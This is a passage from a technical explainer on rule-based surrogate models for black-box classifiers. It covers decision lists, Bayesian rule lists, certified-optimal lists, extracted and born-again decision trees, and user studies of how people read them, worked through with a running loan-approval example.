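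The 2016 paper also adds the predicates of all earlier rules to the length of each listed rule. By this measure, the average rule had 8.46 predicates in the Bayesian list and 3.17 in the IDS decision set. If the 11 rules of the Bayesian list were equally long, each would have only about 1.4 predicates of its own. The comparison therefore depends on adding the earlier predicates, and the paper adds nothing to the length of IDS rules even though IDS ranks them by F1. The reported average for CBA, 8.60 for 32 rules, must be wrong or use another formula, because even one predicate per rule would give an average of 16.5.

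### What short conditions can express

In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) introduced decision lists and examined what they can express when each condition has at most *k* predicates, given yes/no features and two classes. He compared them with trees of depth *k*, which apply at most *k* tests to any input, and with unordered rules with at most *k* predicates each that all assign one class and leave the other as the default. If there are more than two features and *k* is smaller than the number of features, these lists can express every function that the trees or unordered rules can, and some that neither can.

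Part of the proof is that unordered rules that assign the same class cannot conflict, so putting them in any order gives a decision list with the same outputs. For a tree, each path to an approving leaf becomes a rule with at most *k* predicates, and the default rule rejects everyone else.

In the loan example, a decision list with two predicates per rule can reproduce the black box, but no tree of depth 2 can. The three exact approval rules form such a list in any order. If a tree tests income first, an applicant with a high income still needs low debt or long employment, and checking both can take two more tests. The same problem arises if the tree tests debt or employment first.

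Lists can also express more than unordered rules for one class. The list "if not D: reject; else if I: approve; else if J: approve; else reject" has one predicate per rule and agrees with the black box on 95 of the 100 applicants. It approves applicants who have low debt and either a high income or long employment. Unordered one-predicate rules for a single class cannot express this condition, because approval rules can only make single features sufficient and rejection rules can only make them necessary.

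Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found an error in Rivest's proof that decision lists can express more than unordered rules for one class, and replaced it with a stronger result. Their proof uses a function that is positive if either the first feature holds or all the others do, but not both. A decision list can express this function with at most two predicates per condition, whereas unordered rules for one class need at least one condition that tests every feature.

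With 30 features, a list can express this function in 59 rules. The last rule can be "not feature 1: positive", but its effective condition specifies the values of all 30 features. Here, ordering the rules shortens the printed conditions but does not simplify the function.

Decision lists and ranked decision sets are equivalent, so Rivest's result does not make lists more expressive. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that sets, lists and trees all have the same expressive power. This is true if conditions can be any length, but trees can express less when length or depth is limited.

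### Learning a list from the black box's outputs

Rivest also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a list matching every example in a sample, provided one exists with at most *k* predicates per condition. It looks for a condition where all the remaining examples that satisfy it belong to one class, makes it the next rule, removes those examples and repeats. A short list often cannot match a complex black box exactly, so most surrogates need a method that tolerates some disagreement.

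Bayesian rule lists, also called Bayesian decision lists, balance fit against length. The learner takes candidate conditions from an algorithm such as Apriori and scores each list by its posterior probability,

$$P(\text{list}\mid\text{data})\propto P(\text{data}\mid\text{list})\,P(\text{list}).$$

The prior, *P*(list), favors lists whose number of rules and average number of predicates are close to values the user has set. The likelihood, *P*(data | list), is high when most inputs in each effective region have the same class. For a surrogate, these classes are the black box's outputs. If all class proportions are equally likely beforehand, a region with *a* approvals and *r* rejections contributes a factor of

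$$\frac{a!\,r!}{(a+r+1)!}.$$

Both orders of the loan list contain the same rules, so they have the same prior probability. In the original order, the regions contain 5 approvals and 35 rejections, 40 approvals and no rejections, and 8 approvals and 12 rejections. Multiplying their factors gives a likelihood about 38,000 times that of the swapped order. The original order is therefore far more probable, even though it has only five more agreements.

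Trying every possible list would take too long, so the learner searches by making random changes to one, such as adding, removing or moving a rule. Scalable Bayesian rule lists (SBRL) are a faster version of this method. Even a good list may need long conditions to be faithful, as the Bayesian lists for the depression network did.

*RuleMatrix* presents a list surrogate visually for experts in other fields who know little about machine learning. The pipeline starts with the black box's outputs. According to *rule matrix py*, the code repository for the tool by Ming, Qu and Bertini, the software divides numerical features into intervals, finds frequent combinations of predicates and uses SBRL to train the list. The intervals can limit fidelity. If the black box changes its decision at an income of $50,000 but the nearest boundary is at $45,000, no rule can separate the applicants correctly.

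The interface shows the list as a matrix with one row per rule and one column per feature. A reader can look down the debt column to find every earlier test on debt, which makes effective conditions easier to work out. Users can also enter their own inputs. Ming and colleagues evaluated the tool with two use cases and a usability study.

In a follow-up, *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) used a decision tree instead. They argue that a visible hierarchy makes interesting rules easier to find. They left a controlled comparison of trees, tables and plain rule lists to future work, so it is unclear whether readers do better with the tree.

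A random search may miss a better list. Certified-optimal learners, such as CORELS, prove that no list made from the same candidate conditions has a better score. The score is typically the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. The learner does not have to try every list, because later rules cannot correct the errors of earlier ones.

Suppose the candidate conditions in the loan example are "I", "not I", "D" and "not D", and a list's score is its number of disagreements plus its number of rules, so lower is better. The original list scores 13 + 2 = 15. In any list that begins with "I: approve", the first rule produces 10 disagreements. There are at least 8 more among the 20 applicants with low debt but not a high income, because they all meet the same conditions and so get the same prediction. The score is therefore at least 10 + 8 + 1 = 19, and the learner can discard every list that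 begins this way. Checking the other beginnings shows that no list scores below 15.

This guarantee holds only for the given candidates, data and penalty. If the analyst adds "J", the list with 95 agreements scores 5 + 3 = 8. If a certified-optimal surrogate still has low fidelity, searching longer will not help, but the analyst can add candidates or allow more rules.

### The 2016 user study

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford understood decision lists and decision sets. Each student saw either a decision set from IDS or a Bayesian decision list. Both models predicted one of six diseases and were trained on true diagnoses from a data set of about 150,000 patients. They were therefore not surrogates, but reading a surrogate list or set requires the same skills.

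Each student answered ten true-or-false questions about whether some facts about a patient were enough to be certain of a diagnosis. They also wrote two descriptions of the patients the model assigns to a particular disease. Two evaluators marked each description, and the analysis excluded the roughly 11% on which they disagreed.

| Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
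| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average length of a correct description | 31 words | 121 words |

The differences in accuracy are much larger than their standard errors. The eight-second difference on true-or-false questions is only about two standard errors, so it is less certain. The times and lengths for descriptions of the list come from very little data. If half the students saw the list, they wrote about 47 descriptions, of which only about eight were correct.

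Students who saw the decision list often forgot that a rule applies only when the earlier ones do not. Most students described a class as a collection of separate conditions, whichever model they saw. Such descriptions counted as correct for the decision set but not for the list.

However, the decision set also had an order, since it used the rule with the highest F1 when several applied. In the paper's example, a 60-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high enough body mass index satisfies one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes, so knowing that this patient satisfies the lung cancer rule is not enough to be certain of the model's prediction. The paper reports an overlap of 0.09 for the set, which probably means that about 9% of patients satisfied several rules. The study treated the list's order as something students had to understand, but apparently not the set's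 ranking.

The study also compared only one model of each kind, and the list had no rules for two rare blood cancers. The results are strong evidence that people misread lists when describing a class, and the later BETA study also found lower accuracy for lists, though by a smaller margin. But neither study tested people on classifying a patient from a complete record, which is where a list should be easiest to use.

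### When order helps a reader

Someone who uses a decision list to classify an input can stop at the first rule that applies. With the original loan list, 40 applicants need one check and 60 need two, an average of 1.6. The equivalent decision set requires checking both rules for every applicant, then consulting the ranking if both apply. The swapped list averages only 1.45 checks because its first rule covers more people, but it agrees with the black box on five fewer applicants.

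A good opening rule is short, covers many inputs and has few exceptions. "Not D: reject" covers 40 applicants, and later rules then carry only the extra condition "D". If the first rule were "not D and not J: reject", later rules would apply only to applicants with "D or J", which is harder to keep in mind.

Order is also useful for exceptions. Rivest describes a decision list as a general pattern with exceptions, which are listed first. The list "if I and not D: reject; else if I: approve" expresses an exception that the newer version of TURS would ignore. To find the exception, a reader of the general rule only has to check the rules above it.

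To understand a rule in a decision list, a reader also has to take into account the rules above it. This becomes less practical as the list grows, especially with many classes, because a class that appears only near the bottom has no simple description. In a list like the Bayesian one from 2016, with 11 rules of about 1.4 predicates each, someone reading the last rule has to consider about 14 predicates from the rules above it. Yang and van Leeuwen describe a compromise in older methods such as RIPPER, which order the classes but not the rules within each class. A reader still has to rule out the earlier classes, but can read the rules for any one class in any order.

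## Decision trees: avoiding overlap by splitting the input space

To understand a rule in a decision list, a reader has to work out which inputs reach it. A decision tree shows this directly, because the path to each leaf contains all the conditions for reaching it. A tree with three leaves can also represent the loan surrogate. It tests debt first and rejects everyone without low debt. It then tests the income of the remaining applicants, approves those with a high income and rejects the others. These decisions are the same as before, so the tree also agrees with the black box on 87 of the 100 applicants.

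### One leaf per input, but not one class per leaf

A decision tree starts with one region, the whole input space. Each test splits a region into the inputs that pass and the inputs that fail. These two parts do not overlap and together fill the original region, so the leaves form a partition of the input space after any number of splits. The paths to any two leaves separate at some test, so an input must pass that test to reach one leaf and fail it to reach the other.

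A tree's overlap count and ambiguity are therefore both 0 on every data set, and the tree covers every input without a default. But the partition only guarantees that the tree gives one class per leaf, and the black box may assign different classes to inputs in the same leaf.

| Leaf | Applicants | Black box approves | Black box rejects | Leaf's class | Fidelity at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
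| not D | 40 | 5 | 35 | reject | 87.5% |
| D and I | 40 | 40 | 0 | approve | 100% |
| D and not I | 20 | 8 | 12 | reject | 60% |

State and colleagues define the fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the leaf's class. The three fidelity values average 87% when weighted by the number of applicants.

Removing the overlap also removes a warning, because conflicts between rules in the decision set alert the analyst to the 15 applicants with a high income but not low debt. The tree puts all 15 in the leaf "not D". It still gives five of them the wrong class, but its structure doesn't show which ones. If an analyst prints only the classes, "D and not I: reject" looks as reliable as "D and I: approve", so it helps to print the fidelity beside each leaf.

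### From TREPAN to sampling inside each leaf

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, is an early method for extracting a tree from a neural network. State and colleagues describe its tests as having the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold". A tree with the single test "at least two of I, D and J" reproduces the lender's black box with two leaves. However, the leaves' regions are no longer boxes, and a reader has to count conditions to see why someone got the loan.

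In 1996, Breiman and Shang proposed born-again trees. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) quotes their problem of finding the tree that best represents a given prediction function under a given distribution of inputs. To generate extra inputs for a leaf, Breiman and Shang's algorithm uses rejection sampling, which draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the leaf. Bastani and colleagues point out that this yields few new inputs deep in the tree. If 1% of inputs reach a leaf, getting 1,000 of them takes about 100,000 draws.

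Their own algorithm draws inputs from inside the leaf. For numerical features, it works as follows:

1. Fit a distribution *P* to the available inputs. *P* is a mixture of normal distributions, or bell curves, with the features independent within each component.
2. Start with a single leaf that gives every input the most common class.
3. For each leaf, reduce the tests on its path to at most one lower and one upper limit per feature. These limits describe a box.
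4. Calculate how much of each component lies inside the box, and choose a component in proportion to this amount. Then draw each feature from the part of its bell curve between the limits.
5. Draw *n* inputs in this way, query the black box on them, and find the feature and threshold with the highest gain.
6. Split the leaf whose best split has the highest gain. Continue until the tree reaches its size limit or no split has a positive gain.

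The gain measures how much a split separates the black box's classes. For a region *C*, the weighted Gini impurity is

$$H(C)=\Pr[x\in C]\Big(1-\sum_y \Pr[b(x)=y\mid x\in C]^2\Big).$$

The impurity of a region is 0 if the black box gives every input in the region the same class. The gain of a split is the impurity of the region minus the impurities of its two parts.

At the root of the loan tree, the impurity is 1 − 0.53² − 0.47², or 0.498. Splitting on debt leaves impurity of 0.192 among the applicants with low debt and 0.088 among the others, for a gain of 0.219. Splitting on income gains 0.203, so debt comes first. Next, splitting the applicants with low debt by income gains 0.096, while splitting the others by income gains only 0.021, so the tree splits only the low-debt group and has three leaves.

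The split with a gain of 0.021 would not change any output, because both new leaves would reject. If the analyst allows tests on employment, it is better to split the 20 applicants with low debt but not a high income. Employment separates their 8 approvals from their 12 rejections, and the agreement rises to 95.

### What more samples can achieve

Bastani and colleagues prove that their tree converges to the "exact greedy tree" as *n* grows. This is the tree that the same procedure would build if it knew every probability under *P* exactly. Calling it *T*\* and the extracted tree *T*, the theorem states that for any positive ε and δ, a large enough *n* gives

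$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[T(x)\neq T^*(x)]\le\varepsilon$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, a shorter workshop version, print an equals sign where the inequality sign belongs, which would reverse the meaning. The theorem assumes that *P* has a bounded, continuous density on a bounded domain and that no two splits tie for the highest gain.

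The theorem does not guarantee that *T*\* is close to the black box. When limited to income and debt as features and to three leaves, the exact greedy tree agrees with the black box on 87 of the loan applicants. More samples would make the analyst more certain of getting this tree, but would not raise its fidelity.

*T*\* may not be the best tree of its size, because the procedure chooses one split at a time. Suppose a black box approves applicants who have exactly one of two features, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither feature has any gain on its own, so the procedure stops immediately and returns a single-leaf tree that agrees with the black box half the time. A tree with four leaves would match the black box exactly. The theorem excludes exact ties like this one, but a third feature with a tiny gain would break the tie without making the first split useful.

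The theorem also does not specify how large *n* must be. It concerns agreement under the fitted distribution *P*, so the trees could still differ on real inputs if *P* fits the data badly.

### Fidelity and stability in experiments

Bastani and colleagues' tree also matched a neural network more closely than CART did. On the dermatology data, its F1 score against the network was 0.997, compared with 0.964 for CART. For a random forest that predicts students' grades, the mean squared difference from the forest's predictions was 0.40 for their tree and 0.64 for CART.

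The workshop paper also compared trees of 31 nodes on cart-pole, a control task in which a program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The extracted tree chose the same action as the original controller in 86.8% of test cases, and the CART tree in 83.8%. But when the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190.0 and the CART tree 35.6, compared with 200.0 for the original controller, presumably because a wrong move leads to states that the test cases do not represent. A three-point gap in fidelity can therefore matter a great deal if the surrogate is to replace the black box.

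Comparisons with other kinds of surrogate are less conclusive. The trees' lead over rule lists and decision sets was especially large on cart-pole, but binning may explain this, since it turned the task's four inputs into 28. The other task was to explain a forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features. The decision-set learner could not handle this data, so the tree was compared only with the rule list. Binning is less likely to explain the tree's lead here, because age is the only feature that Bastani and colleagues report binning. However, the forest had an F1 score of only 0.24 on the true outcomes, so even a perfect surrogate would describe a poor predictor.

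Because the sampling is random, a second run might produce a different explanation. To check this, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest with each of two algorithms. For every pair of trees, they calculated the share of corresponding nodes that tested the same feature at the same threshold.

| Samples | Bastani and colleagues' trees | Breiman and Shang's born-again trees |
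|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Sampling inside the leaves clearly improves stability, but even with 20,000 samples a third of the nodes differ between two runs. An analyst who presents one tree as the logic of the forest could therefore get a noticeably different tree from another run. Two trees with different nodes can still give the same outputs, since they can apply the same tests in a different order. High stability does not imply high fidelity, because an algorithm that always returned the same wrong tree would have a stability score of 1.

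Sampling also requires many queries to the black box. A tree with 31 nodes has 15 splits, so 20,000 samples per split require at least 300,000 queries. This is easy with a model on the analyst's own computer but may be impossible with a vendor's system that charges for each query.

### How well people read the trees

Bastani and colleagues tested whether 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning could understand extracted trees. For the diabetes forest, the students answered five questions about a tree with 31 nodes and five corresponding questions about a rule list. They answered more accurately with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger than the list.

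One question required students to recognize that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients who take arthritis medication. About 65% of the 46 students answered it correctly, compared with 91% for the corresponding question about the tree. This result supports the 2016 decision-list study's finding that people overlook the conditions that earlier rules impose.

The comparison was limited to one tree, one list and readers who already knew such models well. Bastani and colleagues also adapted the answer options to each model, so the two questions may not have been equally hard. For cart-pole, they used three questions to compare a 15-node tree with a decision set and found no significant difference in accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether trees are easier to read than unordered rules.

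The study also checked whether a correct reading of the surrogate gives a correct answer about the black box, which Lakkaraju and Caruana did not do. For four of the diabetes questions, Bastani and colleagues worked out the true answer by querying the forest on inputs drawn from *P*. The tree's answers were right on all four questions, and the list's were right on three. On cart-pole, the answers from both surrogates were always right. The test is useful, but it has too few questions to show how often a tree would mislead someone.

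### What the trees revealed about the models

The diabetes tree contained a surprising branch that assigned a low risk to patients over 50 with high cholesterol if they also had certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal infection of the nails. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the forest and the data showed the same pattern. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have recommended ways to prevent diabetes. If a clinic used the forest to decide who needs preventive care, it might withdraw that care from patients who were benefiting from it.

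A ranking of features by importance would not have revealed this pattern, because it appears only within one group. Abdominal pain, for example, has a correlation of 0.008 with high risk among all patients, but −0.098 among those over 50 with high cholesterol. None of the features in this branch was among the forest's 40 most important. A tree can show such a pattern because each test applies only to the inputs that passed the earlier ones.

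In the workshop paper, Bastani and colleagues deliberately included an invalid feature, the time until recurrence, in a model that predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. They extracted ten trees of seven nodes, each from a model trained on a different part of the data. The invalid feature appeared in all ten trees and was the first feature tested in six.

A feature's absence from an extracted tree is weaker evidence than its presence. The same paper trained ten forests to predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, with gender as one of the inputs. Gender appeared in seven of the ten extracted trees, and the predictions of those seven forests differed between male and female students by 0.49 points on average. For the other three forests, the average difference was 0.25 points. Someone who read only those three trees might have concluded that gender did not affect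 the forests' predictions.

### What disjoint rules cost

The paths of a decision tree must include the conditions that keep its leaves apart. To reproduce the lender's black box exactly, the tree needs six leaves, whose paths are the six two-level rules from the section on BETA with the income test added to each. Two of these paths have two predicates and four have three, for a total of 16, whereas the three overlapping approval rules contain six. But most of the extra predicates explain the rejections, which the approval rules leave to the default. The next table separates these predicates from the ones added to prevent overlap.

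| Exact rule set | Rules | Predicates | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals only, overlapping | 3 | 6 | within a class |
| Approvals only, disjoint | 3 | 8 | none |
| Both classes, overlapping | 6 | 12 | within a class |
| Both classes, disjoint (the tree's leaves) | 6 | 16 | none |

Making the rules disjoint adds two predicates if they describe only approvals and four if they describe both classes. Counting predicates along each path also overstates the tree's size, because paths share tests. The tree diagram has only five tests, and classifying one of the 100 applicants takes 2.35 tests on average.

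The extra predicates can mislead a reader. Someone with low debt but neither a high income nor long employment follows the path "not I and D and not J: reject". This applicant's low debt did not contribute to the rejection. It is in the path because the tree tests employment only when debt is low.

State and colleagues use the whole path as the explanation, as most rule-based methods do. They contrast it with a sufficient reason, which is a minimal set of the input's feature values that guarantees the tree's output. An analyst can find one by deleting predicates from the path one at a time and checking all leaves compatible with the shorter condition. If those leaves all have the same class, the deleted predicate was redundant. In the example, "not I and not J" is compatible with two leaves, both of which have the class "reject", so "D" is redundant.

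Shortening all the long paths this way gives the six overlapping rules in the table. For example, "not I and not J: reject" now overlaps with "not I and not D: reject" on applicants who have none of the three features. But rules for different classes still cannot overlap, because the tree gives each input only one class.

Redundancy also affects the fidelity figures. In the smaller tree with three leaves, the rule "D and not I: reject" agrees with the black box on 12 of 20 applicants. The shorter rule "Not I: reject" is also true of this tree, and it agrees with the black box on 37 of 45. The explanation's fidelity rises from 60% to 82% without any change to the tree, because the shorter rule also covers 25 easy rejections.

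The size of a tree can grow much faster than in the loan example. Suppose a black box approves anyone who has both features of at least one of ten pairs. Ten overlapping rules with two predicates each, plus a default, reproduce it. A tree that tests the pairs in turn has 1,023 approving leaves and 1,024 rejecting leaves, and no tree can have fewer rejecting leaves. Applicants who lack exactly one feature of each pair can have 2<sup>10</sup> different combinations of missing features. A leaf that rejects one of these applicants has to test all ten missing features, so applicants with different combinations cannot share a leaf. Overlapping rejection rules would also need at least 1,024 rules, but a default avoids this by leaving the rejections unexplained.

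For other functions, allowing overlap saves little. Vidal and Ferry note that a tree may need exponentially many leaves for conditions that count features, like the lender's "at least two of three". For "at least *k* of *n*", a tree without redundant tests always has

$$\binom{n+1}{k}$$

leaves. This gives 6 for the lender and 12,870 for "at least 8 of 15". Overlapping approval rules would still need 6,435 rules in the second case. A decision diagram, which is like a tree except that branches can merge again, needs only 64 tests because it can forget which features held and keep only the counts. TREPAN's kind of test expresses the whole condition at once.

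### Exact trees for random forests

A random forest also divides the input space. The thresholds in all its trees together cut the space into box-shaped cells, and the forest's output is constant within each cell. For example, a forest that tests income only at $30,000 and $50,000 gives the same output for two applicants who differ only in having incomes of $35,000 and $45,000. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) use these cells to find the smallest single tree that gives the same output as the forest on every possible input. Breiman and Shang's trees, despite the similar name, only approximate the ensemble.

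The algorithm works on regions, which here are boxes made up of neighbouring cells. The minimum depth of a tree for a region *R* is 0 if the forest gives all of *R* the same class. Otherwise it is

$$\Phi(R)=1+\min_{\text{splits of }R}\;\max\{\Phi(R_1),\Phi(R_2)\},$$

where *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the two parts of a split. The algorithm stores the answer for each region so that it never has to solve the same one twice, and it uses bounds to skip splits that cannot improve the result.

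Three yes/no features give 8 cells and 27 regions. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion cells and about 250 quadrillion regions. The algorithm usually examines only a small fraction of the regions, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of features.

Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three, after dividing numerical features into ten levels. The table shows averages over ten forests per data set when it minimized the number of leaves.

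| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the smallest exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 | 1,381.45 |
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 | 0.10 |
| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 | 0.23 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 0.01 |
| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 | 17.95 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 | 5.96 |

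On three data sets, the smallest exact tree has fewer leaves than the forest's ten trees combined, but on the breast cancer data it has almost 15 times as many. These forests were small, so larger ones may well need even bigger trees. Minimizing depth instead of the number of leaves cuts the time for breast cancer from 23 minutes to 39 seconds, but the resulting trees have 2,279 leaves on average.

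Many of these leaves contain no training records. Some describe impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man, for which the forest still computes a class. Vidal and colleagues therefore prune every split that has no training records on one side. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all the training records, but it is no longer guaranteed to match on other inputs.

They report that pruning hardly affects performance. For the trees of minimum depth, average test accuracy changed from 0.804 to 0.803. But accuracy is agreement with the true labels, not with the forest, so it does not measure how often the pruned trees' outputs differ from the forest's. On the breast cancer data, accuracy fell from 0.953 to 0.946, so the pruned trees disagreed with the forests on at least 0.7% of test cases.

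A faster version of the algorithm keeps the guarantee but does not try to find the smallest tree. It chooses each split from a random sample of 1,000 cells and creates a leaf only after an integer programming solver has proved that the forest assigns the whole region to one class. On the six data sets, this took 0.28 seconds on average and produced 20% more leaves than the minimum. It also ran in under a minute on a data set with 50 features, although Vidal and colleagues do not report the size of that tree.

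### Tree-based rules for a graph classifier

Trees can also summarize models that take graphs rather than tables as input. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (August 2026) extracts rules from a classifier that labels the nodes of a graph. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are documents, the links are citations and the features are the words in each document. The classifier adds up contributions from the features of a node and of nodes up to two links away.

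The method, AXSGC, first explains each output separately. It looks for a minimal set of features, on the node or its neighbours, that guarantees the output even if any of the other features are deleted. It then records which features appear in this explanation and how many links they are from the node. It trains a decision tree with a depth of at most 12 to predict the classifier's output from these records, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

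The paper compares AXSGC with LogicXGNN, an earlier rule-based method that also used a tree with a maximum depth of 12.

| Data set | AXSGC fidelity | AXSGC rules | Conditions per rule | LogicXGNN fidelity | LogicXGNN rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 2.50 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 8.05 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 9.49 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 4.21 | 69.7% | 153 |

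AXSGC is more faithful on all three citation networks and uses far fewer rules. Even so, its 77 rules for Cora contain about 620 conditions, which is a lot to read. The ten largest leaves cover 80% of Cora's nodes, so a reader could start with those. The PubMed result needs some caution, because the paper also gives 99.9% as the classifier's own accuracy there, compared with 74.4% on Cora and 61.7% on Citeseer.

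The fidelity figures are also not comparable with those of a surrogate trained only on the raw inputs. AXSGC computes each explanation from the classifier's weights and predicted class, so the tree's input records contain information about that class. This may account for part of the high fidelity. It also means that applying the rules to a new node requires running the classifier on it first.
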